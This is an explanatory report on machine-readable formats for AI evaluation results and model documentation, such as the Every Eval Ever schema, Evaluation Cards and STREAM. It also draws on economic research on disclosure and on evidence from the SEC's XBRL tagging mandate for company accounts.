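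The EU's Model Documentation Form for general-purpose AI models is part of the voluntary code of practice that also sets deadlines for incident reports. It has fields for the provider's name, release dates, architecture, types of input and output, size, licence, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. Marks beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Some answers are numbers or ticked boxes, such as a range for the model's size, but many are short passages of prose.

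The form is a text document, not a machine-readable file. It has no schema for validating completed copies, and software would have to extract the answers before using them. A schema would help the AI Office more than the public, because companies that sign the code keep the form on file and provide it on request but don't have to publish it.

### Every Eval Ever, block by block

Test results have a more detailed format, which is needed because the same model can get different scores on the same test. For example, the published scores for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, include 63.7 from a harness called HELM and 48.8 from another called lm-eval-harness. A reader who saw only one of these scores would have had no reason to suspect that another harness had produced a different one.

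Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, present a shared JSON schema for such results and a public database that uses it. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which contributors had translated from 31 reporting formats. A shortened record for the HELM score might look like this (the score and the harness are real, and the other values are illustrative):

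```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1777900000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1777900000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "helm", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": { "id": "meta/llama-65b" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "mmlu",
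    "source_data": { "source_type": "other" },
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous"
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 63.7 },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 0 }
    }
  }]
}
```

The source block records whether the contributor copied a score from a paper or leaderboard ("documentation") or the score came directly from a test run. It also records whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test, which matters because a developer has an interest in a high score.

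The model block records the model's name and how the tester accessed it, through a company's online service or with software on the tester's own machines. The same model can produce different outputs through different services.

The configuration block holds optional settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The schema requires the record's creation time, but not the time of the test.

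The results block contains the score, the type of scale, its range, and whether lower is better. Readers need these details to interpret the score, because 0.31 is good on a test of how much toxic text a model produces but poor on a test of whether the programs it writes work.

An optional companion file stores each test item and the model's answer to it. It can also hold whole conversations and the steps an AI agent took with its tools. Each item can carry a hash, a short code computed from the question and the reference answer, so that items with the same content have the same code.

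Batzner and colleagues showed why this is useful when they reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models. In one benchmark, which tests whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with identical numbering, so matching by number would have paired them all. The hashes showed that the two runs had no questions in common. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows that HELM sampled from. In another benchmark, one model's official score was zero because every stored answer was empty. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as a stop signal.

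### Partial records, run identifiers and permanent entries

The schema has few required fields, so contributors can enter old results even when nobody recorded the settings. Each run gets a random identifier rather than one computed from its settings, because two runs with the same recorded settings can still differ in ways that nobody wrote down. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay in the database as valid records.

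The drawback is that a run submitted twice also gets two codes. The validator warns of likely duplicates but accepts them, so whoever analyses the data must remove them. The codes have also failed at least once. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a record of comments on the schema from the group that developed it, results from two different benchmarks ended up with the same file name.

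Converters save contributors much of the typing by turning logs from HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, into records that fit the schema. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. Converting a log requires choices beyond renaming fields, and some are questionable. When the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for a test item, it enters a score of zero and marks the answer as wrong. An analyst studying which questions are hardest could then mistake missing data for failure.

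Nobody can overwrite a record once the database has accepted it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record and links the old one to it. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and the reason for the retraction. If two parties disagree about a score, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they don't rule on which of two sound test runs is right. These rules let other researchers repeat an analysis on the same data, and they make it hard for a company to quietly remove an embarrassing score.

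The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that can now copy scores for four benchmarks from the Every Eval Ever database to the matching Hugging Face model pages, with a link back to the full record. The tool flags any score that conflicts with one already on the page. But a model's author can reject or hide scores that other people submit, so the page may make the model look better than the database does.

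### One loss, two perplexities

Even an honestly reported score with a familiar name can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check how much worse a model became when they compressed it to make it cheaper to run.

To compute it, a harness has the model predict a text piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For each token the harness takes the probability that the model gave to the correct one and computes the negative of its natural logarithm, which is large when the model found the token surprising. The sum of these values is the total loss, L. The harness then divides L by the length of the text and takes the exponential. Length, however, can mean the number of tokens, T, or the number of words, W:

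```
token perplexity = exp(L / T)
word perplexity  = exp(L / W)
```

For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues report a token perplexity of 5.47 and a word perplexity of 8.79, both computed from the same total loss. Word perplexity is higher because the loss is divided by the number of words, which is smaller than the number of tokens. The natural logarithms of the two scores give a loss of 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word, which implies about 1.28 tokens per word.

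Mixing token and word perplexity could reverse a conclusion. Suppose a team compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a token perplexity of 6.0, equivalent to a word perplexity of about 9.9. The published word perplexity for the original model is 8.79, so compression made the model worse. Comparing 6.0 directly with 8.79 would suggest that compression improved it.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models, even when everyone uses the same one. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 by token and 12.29 by word. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's by token but only 28% lower by word, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

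Every Eval Ever avoids the confusion by storing "word_perplexity" and "byte_perplexity" under separate names, which its converter copies from the harness. Contributors, however, entered the token scores by hand and named the metric themselves, so avoiding confusion depends on them choosing names consistently. In the July 2026 review, the field for the metric's identifier drew nine open comments, more than any other part of the schema.

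### Where a score belongs

Benchmark names cause similar trouble, since one name may cover a family of tests, a single test or one part of it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, address this with a public website that combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It places every score on a path with five levels. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH", a set of mathematics problems:

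| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that the claim is based on one part of one test. A company that advertised "99% on MATH" would leave out most of that information.

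A path identifies what someone measured but not how. Three organisations report GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and their figures range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Evaluation Cards show a warning when scores for the same path differ by more than 5%. The warning lists any differences in the recorded settings. The threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for chance, so it will raise false alarms on small benchmarks, where a few lucky answers can move the score by that much. Three other signals cover missing settings, gaps in the documentation, and whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.

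Model names in evaluation results vary as much as product names do in incident reports. Every Eval Ever's list of its 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Merging them would move the model from seventh place to second. The list also has both "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro". Evaluation Cards add a layer that maps such variants to one identifier.

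### STREAM and Eval Factsheets

Some proposals specify what to report without specifying a data format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 questions in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, its performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some questions apply only in certain cases. For example, if people graded the answers, the report should give their level of agreement, and if a model did, the report should state whether anyone compared it with human graders.

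Every Eval Ever has no main field for many of these questions. STREAM covers which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A regulator would probably learn more about how dangerous a model is from these answers than from its temperature setting.

STREAM can also reveal changes that a benchmark's name doesn't show. OpenAI's report on its o3 model includes results from a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, in which the company had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, but it also means the scores aren't comparable with those on the original. A report that follows STREAM has to describe the type of question. In an Every Eval Ever record, the change might appear only in an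 optional field for additional details.

However, only a reader can judge most of STREAM's criteria. One criterion is whether the report describes the testing techniques "in sufficient detail", and experts may well disagree about that. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template and a scoring guide, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare three companies' reports. STREAM lets developers withhold from the public any details that could help an attacker, if they show those details to an independent body and publish a statement from it.

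Eval Factsheets, which Bordes and colleagues proposed in 2025, are questionnaires about evaluation methods. Each one covers who created the method and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and any evidence that it is reliable. Most answers stay the same whichever model is tested, so a benchmark's creators could fill in the sheet once.

| Format | What it describes | Form | What software can check |
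|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | One test run on one model | JSON with a published schema | Required fields, types and permitted values |
| Evaluation Cards | All collected results for a model or benchmark | Website built on Every Eval Ever and other data | Missing settings, source of the score, diverging scores |
| STREAM | Tests for dangerous abilities and the conclusions from them | Checklist and text template | Very little without a human reader |
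| Eval Factsheets | The design of an evaluation | Questionnaire | Whether answers are present, if someone builds a form |

The four largely complement each other. A developer could publish a STREAM report, attach an Every Eval Ever record for each score in it, and link to a factsheet for each benchmark. But that would mean three kinds of document for one set of tests, and some facts, such as the number of test questions, might have to appear in more than one.

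### Permissive or strict?

Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards deliberately allow blank fields. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms with many compulsory fields have seen little use, and that a partly filled record can still be compared with others on the fields it has. Requiring every field would also have excluded nearly everything collected so far, since 98% of the results in Every Eval Ever don't identify the service that ran the model. IBM Research, one of the organisations involved, likewise says in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that allowing blank fields keeps valuable data in the system.

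Some of the schema's contributors want it to be stricter. The July 2026 review listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. One contributor proposed a required field for how the tester ran the model, with a link to the weights if they are public. Another suggested "strict typing". A third complained that the schema did not distinguish an average over many tests from the result of a single test, so the contributor's software had to guess which one a result was.

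Making the harness field compulsory has not made its entries consistent, because its values are not restricted. Contributors may enter "unknown", and those who used their own code have typed many different things. The reviewers had not decided whether "unknown" should be the standard entry for every type of field. It does little harm in a text field, but a placeholder in a numeric field could be included in an average by mistake.

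Even with stricter types, contributors could still interpret a field differently. The field for the evaluator's relationship to the model accepts only a few values, yet contributors have used it inconsistently. The website LLM Stats republishes scores from many sources, including the companies that built the models. If a contributor labels a company's score "third party" because it came from the website, the record passes validation, and Evaluation Cards may then present the company's own claim as independent evidence. A proposed fix would base the label on who ran the test, but it was still under discussion in July.

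The permissive side has the better argument about old results, because no rule can recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Its argument is weaker for new results, because a company that has just tested its own model has the temperature, harness version and date in its logs, and a converter can easily copy them. The schema could use its source block to require the settings for direct test runs and leave them optional for scores copied from papers. It already has one such conditional rule, which requires the model's output in a record of a single question and answer, and the messages in a record of a conversation.

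## What theory predicts about standardised disclosure

Economists have studied standardised disclosure for decades, mostly with company accounts in mind. Whether a format should allow blank fields, as Every Eval Ever does, is a small part of that subject. Their work gives reasons to expect both benefits and harm from standard formats. Much of it assumes that readers trade shares for profit, so some of its conclusions apply to AI reports better than others.

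### Cheaper reading, and for whom

*Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) divides the work of reading a disclosure into three steps. A reader must learn that the disclosure exists (awareness), extract a figure from it (acquisition), and work out what the figure means for the decision at hand (integration). Each step takes time or money, so a published report is not fully public in practice. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, common in economic models, that investors absorb every published fact without effort or expense. According to *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, the more time or money it takes to extract a statistic from public data, the less completely share prices reflect it.

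A schema mainly reduces the work of acquisition. A program can find the number of people affected in the SiftHire record without anyone opening the file. Integration still takes considerable work, because someone has to judge whether 212 rejected applicants is a lot for that kind of tool.

Skilled readers may gain first, since they already have the software and the staff to use it. Hwang, Kim and Laux (2025), in *Real Effects of Information Processing Costs*, model a professional trader and a group of ordinary investors who sometimes buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The trader chooses how precise her information will be, on a scale (α) from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect. For each dollar invested in the company, her choice works out as follows:

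```
cost of information         = (c / 2) × α²
expected trading gain       = K × α
best choice of α            = K / c
trading gain at that choice = K² / c
```

Here c is the processing cost, and K depends on the company's prospects and on how much the ordinary investors trade. If a new format halves c, the trader's precision and trading gain both double, as long as c stays above K. Her gain comes entirely from the ordinary investors, who in this model lack the time and skill to use the format themselves. Better-informed prices also make it easier to reward managers for good work. Hwang and colleagues find that investment first rises as processing costs fall, then declines as ordinary investors demand compensation for their expected losses.

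Much of this is specific to trading. A journalist who can't search incident reports in seconds is no worse off because a regulator can. But some users of AI reports have opposing interests. Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses in a model, and a company's lawyers may have better tools than the person suing it.

The theory's prediction about timing still applies. In the first years of a compulsory format, large and well-equipped readers should benefit more than small ones, and the gap should narrow only when someone supplies cheap tools. Studies of XBRL have tested this prediction.

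### Why voluntary adoption can stall

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses products that become more useful as more people use them. Reporting formats have this property. If only one developer uses a schema, readers have nothing to compare its reports with and little reason to write software for them.

Suppose a developer must spend $50,000 to convert its reports to a standard format, and gains $5,000 from each other developer that uses the same format, through shared tools and easier comparison. Adoption pays only if more than ten others adopt. In an industry of 30 developers, each would gain $95,000 if everyone adopted, but none has a reason to go first. Rival formats make the problem worse, because developers may wait to see which one becomes the standard.

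A mandate could solve this, but it isn't always necessary. In Hu and Wu (2025), *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization*, each company has an accounting method that suits it best, and investors divide limited attention among the methods in use. A company that leaves the common method reports more precisely but draws attention away from the method that the others share, and it ignores that cost. The case for a mandate depends on how much attention investors have:

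| Investors' attention | Best arrangement | Does a mandate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Very scarce | Each company uses its own method | No |
| Moderately scarce | A common method | No; companies adopt it because investors would neglect an outlier |
| Moderately plentiful | A common method | Yes; an outlier still gets enough attention to make leaving worthwhile |
| Very plentiful | Some or all companies use their own methods | No |

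The model assumes that companies want investors to be as well informed as possible. A developer that has had an embarrassing incident does not want this, so the model probably understates the case for making AI incident reports compulsory.

If network effects are strong, voluntary adoption should stay low for a long time, then rise quickly once a large developer, customer or regulator commits to a format. A slow, steady rise unrelated to the number of existing users would be evidence against the theory. Every Eval Ever partly avoids the problem of low adoption, because volunteers convert developers' results into its schema even if the developers don't adopt it.

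### Standard categories and custom tags

A common method also has a cost in accuracy, which Hu and Wu express as a distance:

```
uncertainty after a report =
    minimum uncertainty + (distance from company to method)²
```

In their example, Southwest flies mainly within the United States and United has more international flights, so the two airlines may need different methods to show how their aircraft lose value. If both must use the same method, investors can compare their accounts more easily, but the accounts describe at least one of the airlines less well.

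Because the formula squares the distance, a company twice as far from the standard method loses four times as much accuracy. The same reasoning applies, at least roughly, to categories of harm. Choosing from the list loses little accuracy in an ordinary case but a lot in an unusual one, so a reporter with an unusual case will want a custom tag, like the one for lost wages in the SiftHire record.

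Banning custom tags might not improve comparability. *Are Financial Statements More Comparable When GAAP Restricts Managers' Discretion?* reports that accounts are on average less comparable when rules restrict managers' choices. The effect is strongest when the underlying transactions differ, because strict rules can make unlike transactions look alike. Similarly, if the reporter had to file the deepfake romance scam under chatbots in ETSI's annex, it would look like a different kind of incident.

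Discretion also affects readers differently. Dye (1995), in *Discretion vs Uniformity*, shows that wider discretion eases the conflict between a company's current shareholders and its manager, but can do harm when prospective shareholders rely on the same accounts and some parts of earnings are hard to measure. The case for discretion is probably weaker for AI incident reports than for a developer's internal records, because incident reports go largely to outsiders who cannot check the details.

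If reporters invent custom tags because the standard list doesn't fit, the tags should be most common among companies with unusual products and become rarer as the list's maintainers add the popular ones. If reporters invent them to hide bad news, the tags should cluster around bad results, even at companies with ordinary products.

### Neglected work and gamed indicators

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. They discuss proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the test covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

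In the simplest version of the argument, an hour of the teacher's work takes the same effort on either task. A teacher who responds only to pay will spend every hour on the task with the higher reward, so an employer who wants both tasks done must reward them equally. If nobody can measure creative thinking, its reward is zero, so the reward for test scores must be zero too.

With incident reports, too, an authority can easily check whether a developer filled in every field on time, but it can't easily tell how hard the engineers looked for the cause. If fines depend only on the fields, safety staff have a reason to spend their time on the form rather than on the investigation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Compliance staff, or a program, could fill in the dates and codes while engineers investigate.

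Without such a division, free-text descriptions should become shorter or more repetitive once an authority starts grading the structured fields. If the descriptions stay as informative as before, filling in the form probably does not take effort away from the investigation.

Besides neglecting what isn't measured, people may manipulate the measurements. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina geography teacher who gave her students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

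This problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a regularity in past data tends to break down once authorities rely on it to control something. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he made the remark as a throwaway joke about monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had chosen monetary targets because of their past relationships with other economic measures, and those relationships broke down most severely for the chosen targets. In *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), Steele points out that the regularity may be real rather than a false correlation, but that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

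The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the 1970s. His examples included American police forces that, under political pressure to reduce crime, recorded serious offences as minor ones.

A severity code may track real harm quite well while nobody acts on it. Once "serious incident" triggers an investigation, companies have a reason to choose "incident" instead, and the code could become less accurate. Researchers could test for this by comparing the codes with hospital records or insurance claims before and after the code starts to trigger investigations. Goodhart's law predicts that the codes will match those records less closely afterwards, and that an unusual number of cases will fall just below the threshold for "serious incident".

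### When does honest coding pay?

Suppose that a milder severity code saves a firm $100,000 and that being caught costs it $1 million. If p is the chance of an audit, and an audit always exposes a false code, then:

```
expected gain from miscoding = $100,000 − p × $1,000,000
```

The gain is zero when p is 0.10, so honest coding pays only when the chance of an audit exceeds 10%. The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

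| Assumption | Honest coding pays if the chance of an audit exceeds |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 10% |
| Auditors detect only half of false codes | 20% |
| Auditors detect half, and half the time the firm then persuades them that the code was a fair reading | 40% |
| Basic case, but being caught costs $5 million | 2% |

Vague categories give a firm a defence for not disclosing a problem. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers responded to unclear rules about which safety-defect documents they had to hand over. Some denied that a problem was a safety matter, and one later issued a voluntary recall for the same fault.

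Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's study of state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Clearer definitions can therefore partly substitute for more frequent audits.

The model leaves out several things that make honest reporting more likely. Authorities can audit suspicious reports instead of choosing at random, and a firm caught once can expect closer attention and perhaps lawsuits. Many people also report honestly even when misreporting would be more profitable. But the model also ignores that the manager who chooses the code may bear none of the $1 million cost, which makes honest reporting less likely.

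The model also assumes that every wrong code is deliberate. A firm that fears a large fine for an honest mistake might label every incident serious, which would make the category useless. It might also file nothing, which would leave no report to audit.

Reports are sometimes miscoded, as when a medical device report carries too mild a category. If reporters do this because they calculate that it benefits them, false codes should be rarer where audits are frequent and penalties are high. If the error rate is the same everywhere, reporters are more likely confused about the categories, and clearer definitions would help more than fines.

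### Punishment and silence

The main argument for confidential, non-punitive channels is that companies may otherwise file nothing, since people are unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. After reviewing nine US industries, Wei and Heim conclude that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

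Research suggests that close attention from investors can have a similar effect without fines. Bertomeu, Hu and Liu, in *Disclosure and Investor Inattention*, find that companies disclose more as investors' attention increases, but only up to a point. Very attentive investors are better at recognising unfavourable news, which deters companies from volunteering it. Machine-readable formats make close attention easier, so they could reduce voluntary reports of bad news.

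NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the standard example of a successful non-punitive channel. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

Most safety incidents do little damage, so a reporting system that covers only disasters misses most of the warnings. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

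Confidentiality alone is not enough to get companies to take part. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022. AI developers may be equally reluctant because they compete fiercely.

Critics reply that these channels weaken accountability. An investigator cannot easily follow up an anonymous report, and customers never learn which company keeps making the same mistake. Requiring companies to report to an authority that can enforce the rules may also prevent harm. Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices.

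A fall in reports after the first fines could mean that products became safer or that more incidents went unreported, so report counts alone cannot settle this dispute. An independent measure of harm, such as consumer complaints, can distinguish between these explanations. If punishment discourages reporting, reports should fall while complaints stay level. If it deters careless behaviour, complaints should fall too.

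Both effects may occur, for different kinds of event. A company can rarely hide a death, but it can easily keep quiet about a near miss that only its own engineers saw. This is a reason to make reports compulsory for severe harm and to have a separate confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot impose fines.

A common schema would help analysts combine the two sets of records, but it would also make confidentiality harder to protect. Analysts need the exact date and the system's code to spot duplicates, and those fields are the most likely to reveal who filed the report.

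## Natural experiments: what happened when company accounts had to be tagged

From 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to tag their accounts in XBRL. The rule changed the format of the accounts but not the information companies had to disclose. Researchers could therefore test whether a standard format benefits well-equipped readers first, and whether companies change what they write once software can read it.

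### One figure, from page to tag

Suppose an invented manufacturer, Harrow Pumps, prints "Cash and cash equivalents: 412" in its balance sheet. A person looks at the column heading to find the date, 31 December 2010, and at the top of the page to learn that the amounts are in millions of dollars. In XBRL, the same figure looks like this:

```xml
<us-gaap:CashAndCashEquivalentsAtCarryingValue
    contextRef="AsOf_2010-12-31"
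    unitRef="USD"
    decimals="-6">412000000</us-gaap:CashAndCashEquivalentsAtCarryingValue>
```

The long name is an element of the US taxonomy of items in company accounts. *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) reports that the first version had more than 15,000 elements. The context reference points to another part of the file, which identifies the company and gives the date. For a figure such as revenue, that part would give a start and end date instead. The unit is US dollars, and "-6" means that the amount is accurate to the nearest million.

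Another company may label the same item "Cash and equivalents". If both companies use the same element, a program can compare the two figures without interpreting either page. A company that finds no suitable element may create a custom tag.

### Why a staggered start is useful

The SEC required the largest companies to tag their accounts first, according to *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). The SEC measured size by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors can trade.

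| Public float | Tags required in annual reports for years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| At least $5 billion | 15 June 2009 |
| At least $700 million | 15 June 2010 |
| All other companies | 15 June 2011 |

During the phase-in some companies had tags and others did not, which allows a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tags raised the cost of trading a company's shares. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

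| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to use tags | 10 cents | 13 cents | +3 |
| Companies not yet covered | 20 cents | 22 cents | +2 |
| Effect of tags | | | +1 |

Costs rose by 3 cents at companies with tags (first row) and by 2 cents at companies without them. The 2-cent rise presumably came from something that affected the whole market, so only the remaining 1 cent can be attributed to the tags. The second group had higher costs from the start, but this doesn't affect the result because the method compares changes, not levels.

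The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That is a strong assumption here, because the first group consisted of very large companies and the rule came just after the financial crisis, which may have affected large and small companies differently. Researchers try to address this by comparing similar companies, checking whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, and running placebo tests, which look for an effect where tags should not have had one.

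US bank regulators moved their quarterly Call Reports, in which banks report their finances, to XBRL in 2005 without a staggered start, so these comparisons are not possible. Comparing errors and processing times before and after such a switch can show whether the new system as a whole worked better than the old one, but not how much of the improvement came from the tags, because new software, new checks and extra attention from the banks may all arrive in the same quarter.

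Error counts before and after a switch to tagging are especially hard to interpret. If the new software rejects any report whose totals do not add up, that error will disappear from the regulator's files, but the remaining figures may be no more accurate than before.

### Higher trading costs in the first year

Share dealers quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling. They widen the gap, called the spread, when they fear that some customers know more than they do, so economists treat a wide spread as a sign of unequal information. The SEC expected tags to reduce this inequality by letting small investors search company accounts as easily as large investors could.

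Blankespoor, Miller and White tested this in a 2014 study. They compared companies that had to adopt XBRL with similar companies that did not, using roughly 1,250 annual reports from just before and after the change. For each company, they compared trading around the report date with trading on ordinary days. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that the gap between institutions and individuals had widened.

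Spreads widened at the tagged companies relative to the others. Each trade also moved the share price more, and trading volume fell, particularly for small trades. The results were similar when the researchers left out financial companies, and when they left out companies that had filed reports in the second half of 2008, at the height of the crisis.

The likely explanation is that large investors could use the tagged data and small ones could not. Good software for analysing XBRL was scarce, so investors had to build or adapt their own. Small investors may have traded less because they suspected they were at a disadvantage, while dealers widened their spreads for the same reason. The theory of processing costs predicts this for the first years of a compulsory format.

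However, few investors seem to have used the data. Harris and Morsfield surveyed 26 analysts and investors for Columbia University in 2012, and only 8%, or about two people, used XBRL data in their models or analyses. Those who did believed it gave them information they could not get as efficiently elsewhere. A few well-equipped traders could be enough to worry dealers, but this survey is too small to show that they did.

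Other early results were more favourable. Among 428 of the first companies to adopt XBRL, share prices became less volatile around filings, and the result held when researchers matched 326 of them with companies that did not tag their accounts. Lower volatility and wider spreads could occur together. If a few informed traders act on a report immediately, the price may settle sooner, but everyone who trades with them still faces a wider spread.

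### Small institutions gained on large ones

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied only professional investors. They used a consulting firm's records of trades by 982 institutions, which cover about a tenth of institutional trading in the United States and show what each institution bought and sold each day. They classed institutions in the top quarter by yearly trading volume as large and the rest as small. The main analysis ran from 2007 to 2010 and left out passive investors, who rarely trade in response to a report.

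One measure was speed, the fraction of an institution's trading in a company's shares over seven days that happened in the first three. The seven days started the day before the annual report. An institution that traded $10 million over the seven days, $6 million of it in the first three, would score 0.6. After companies adopted XBRL, small institutions' speed, trading volume around the report and likelihood of trading more than usual all increased more than large institutions' did.

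Faster trading is only useful if the trades are good, so the researchers also measured whether institutions bought shares that were about to rise and sold shares that were about to fall. In their example, an institution sells 300 shares at $4.10, then buys 300 at $4.30 and 400 at $4.50. Three days after the report the price is $5.00:

```
sale at $4.10:       300 × ($4.10 − $5.00) = −$270
purchase at $4.30:   300 × ($5.00 − $4.30) = +$210
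purchase at $4.50:   400 × ($5.00 − $4.50) = +$200
total:               $140 on $4,320 of trades = 3.24%
```

On this measure, too, small institutions improved more than large ones. There was modest evidence, in three of the five measures, that they gained most from complex reports, meaning those with the most tags.

The placebo tests make a coincidence less likely. Companies usually announce their earnings before they file the annual report, and the announcements were not in XBRL. The gap in responsiveness between small and large institutions did not change around these announcements. Tags also had no detectable effect on passive investors. The results were similar when the researchers dropped 2008 and 2009 to exclude the financial crisis.

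Later improvements in tools can't fully explain why one study found that XBRL did harm and the other found that it did good, because the two studies overlap. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' sample, 286 of 843 companies had adopted XBRL in 2010, compared with only 13 of 949 in 2009. Most of the 286 were probably companies from the first wave, which usually filed their first tagged annual reports in early 2010. Blankespoor, Miller and White studied much the same companies at much the same time.

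The studies differ mainly in which investors they compared. A small investment firm had analysts and spreadsheets but may not have been able to afford a system like Morgan Stanley's ModelWare, which already converted company data into a machine-readable form. Tags gave such a firm the machine-readable data that its larger rivals already had. A private investor with no analytical software gained little and now faced more competitors who could read the accounts quickly. Small institutions could therefore catch up with large ones while individuals fell further behind both.

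Time probably mattered too. Blankespoor, Miller and White saw signs that the rise in trading costs faded in later years. Early filings contained many errors, and users needed financial expertise to spot them. Bhattacharya and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended their data to 2012, although for the last two years they had to use broker size as a rough substitute for institution size.

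### Did share prices become more accurate?

Trading costs show who gains from a format, but not whether readers as a group understand companies better. *The Effect of New Information Technologies on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Hirshleifer and Ma, 2024) addresses that question more directly by studying anomalies, which are patterns in share prices that let investors predict unusually high or low returns from public information. Many economists attribute anomalies to mispricing, as when investors are slow to notice a warning in the accounts.

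Hirshleifer and Ma found that XBRL reduced mispricing for anomalies based on accounting data but not for other anomalies. If markets had simply become more efficient during those years, mispricing should have fallen for both kinds. Hirshleifer and Ma also found effects of a similar size for EDGAR, the SEC's free website for company filings, which opened in the 1990s. Making public accounts easier to process seems to have helped about as much as putting them online.

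Investors may have expected such benefits. *What do the markets say?* (2018) reports that US share prices reacted positively to steps towards the XBRL mandate. It used returns in countries without a mandate to estimate how US prices would otherwise have moved. The reaction was stronger for companies whose information was harder to process. This is weaker evidence than a study of actual use, because it reflects what investors expected, and other news on the same days may also have moved prices.

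The details of the format also mattered. Under the original rule, companies filed a web page for people to read and a separate XBRL file for software. In June 2018 the SEC required companies to move to Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the web page. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* found that share prices then reflected financial information faster at the companies that switched. The results of the early studies therefore reflect the rather awkward use of separate files as well as the effect of making accounts machine-readable.

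### More numbers, harder prose

Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies published more numbers in the footnotes to their accounts when they had to tag those numbers in detail, although closer reading might have led them to disclose less. The footnotes give details such as the interest rate and repayment date of each loan. The SEC introduced this tagging separately from the tagging of the main statements and did not require companies to add any numbers.

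When detailed tagging began, companies increased the number of figures in their footnotes relative to similar companies that did not yet have to tag theirs. Two other methods of isolating the effect gave the same result. Blankespoor's explanation is that a company gains little from publishing a detail nobody will read, and loses little by leaving it out. Once software can compare the footnotes of every company in an industry, investors and regulators can see what each company has left out.

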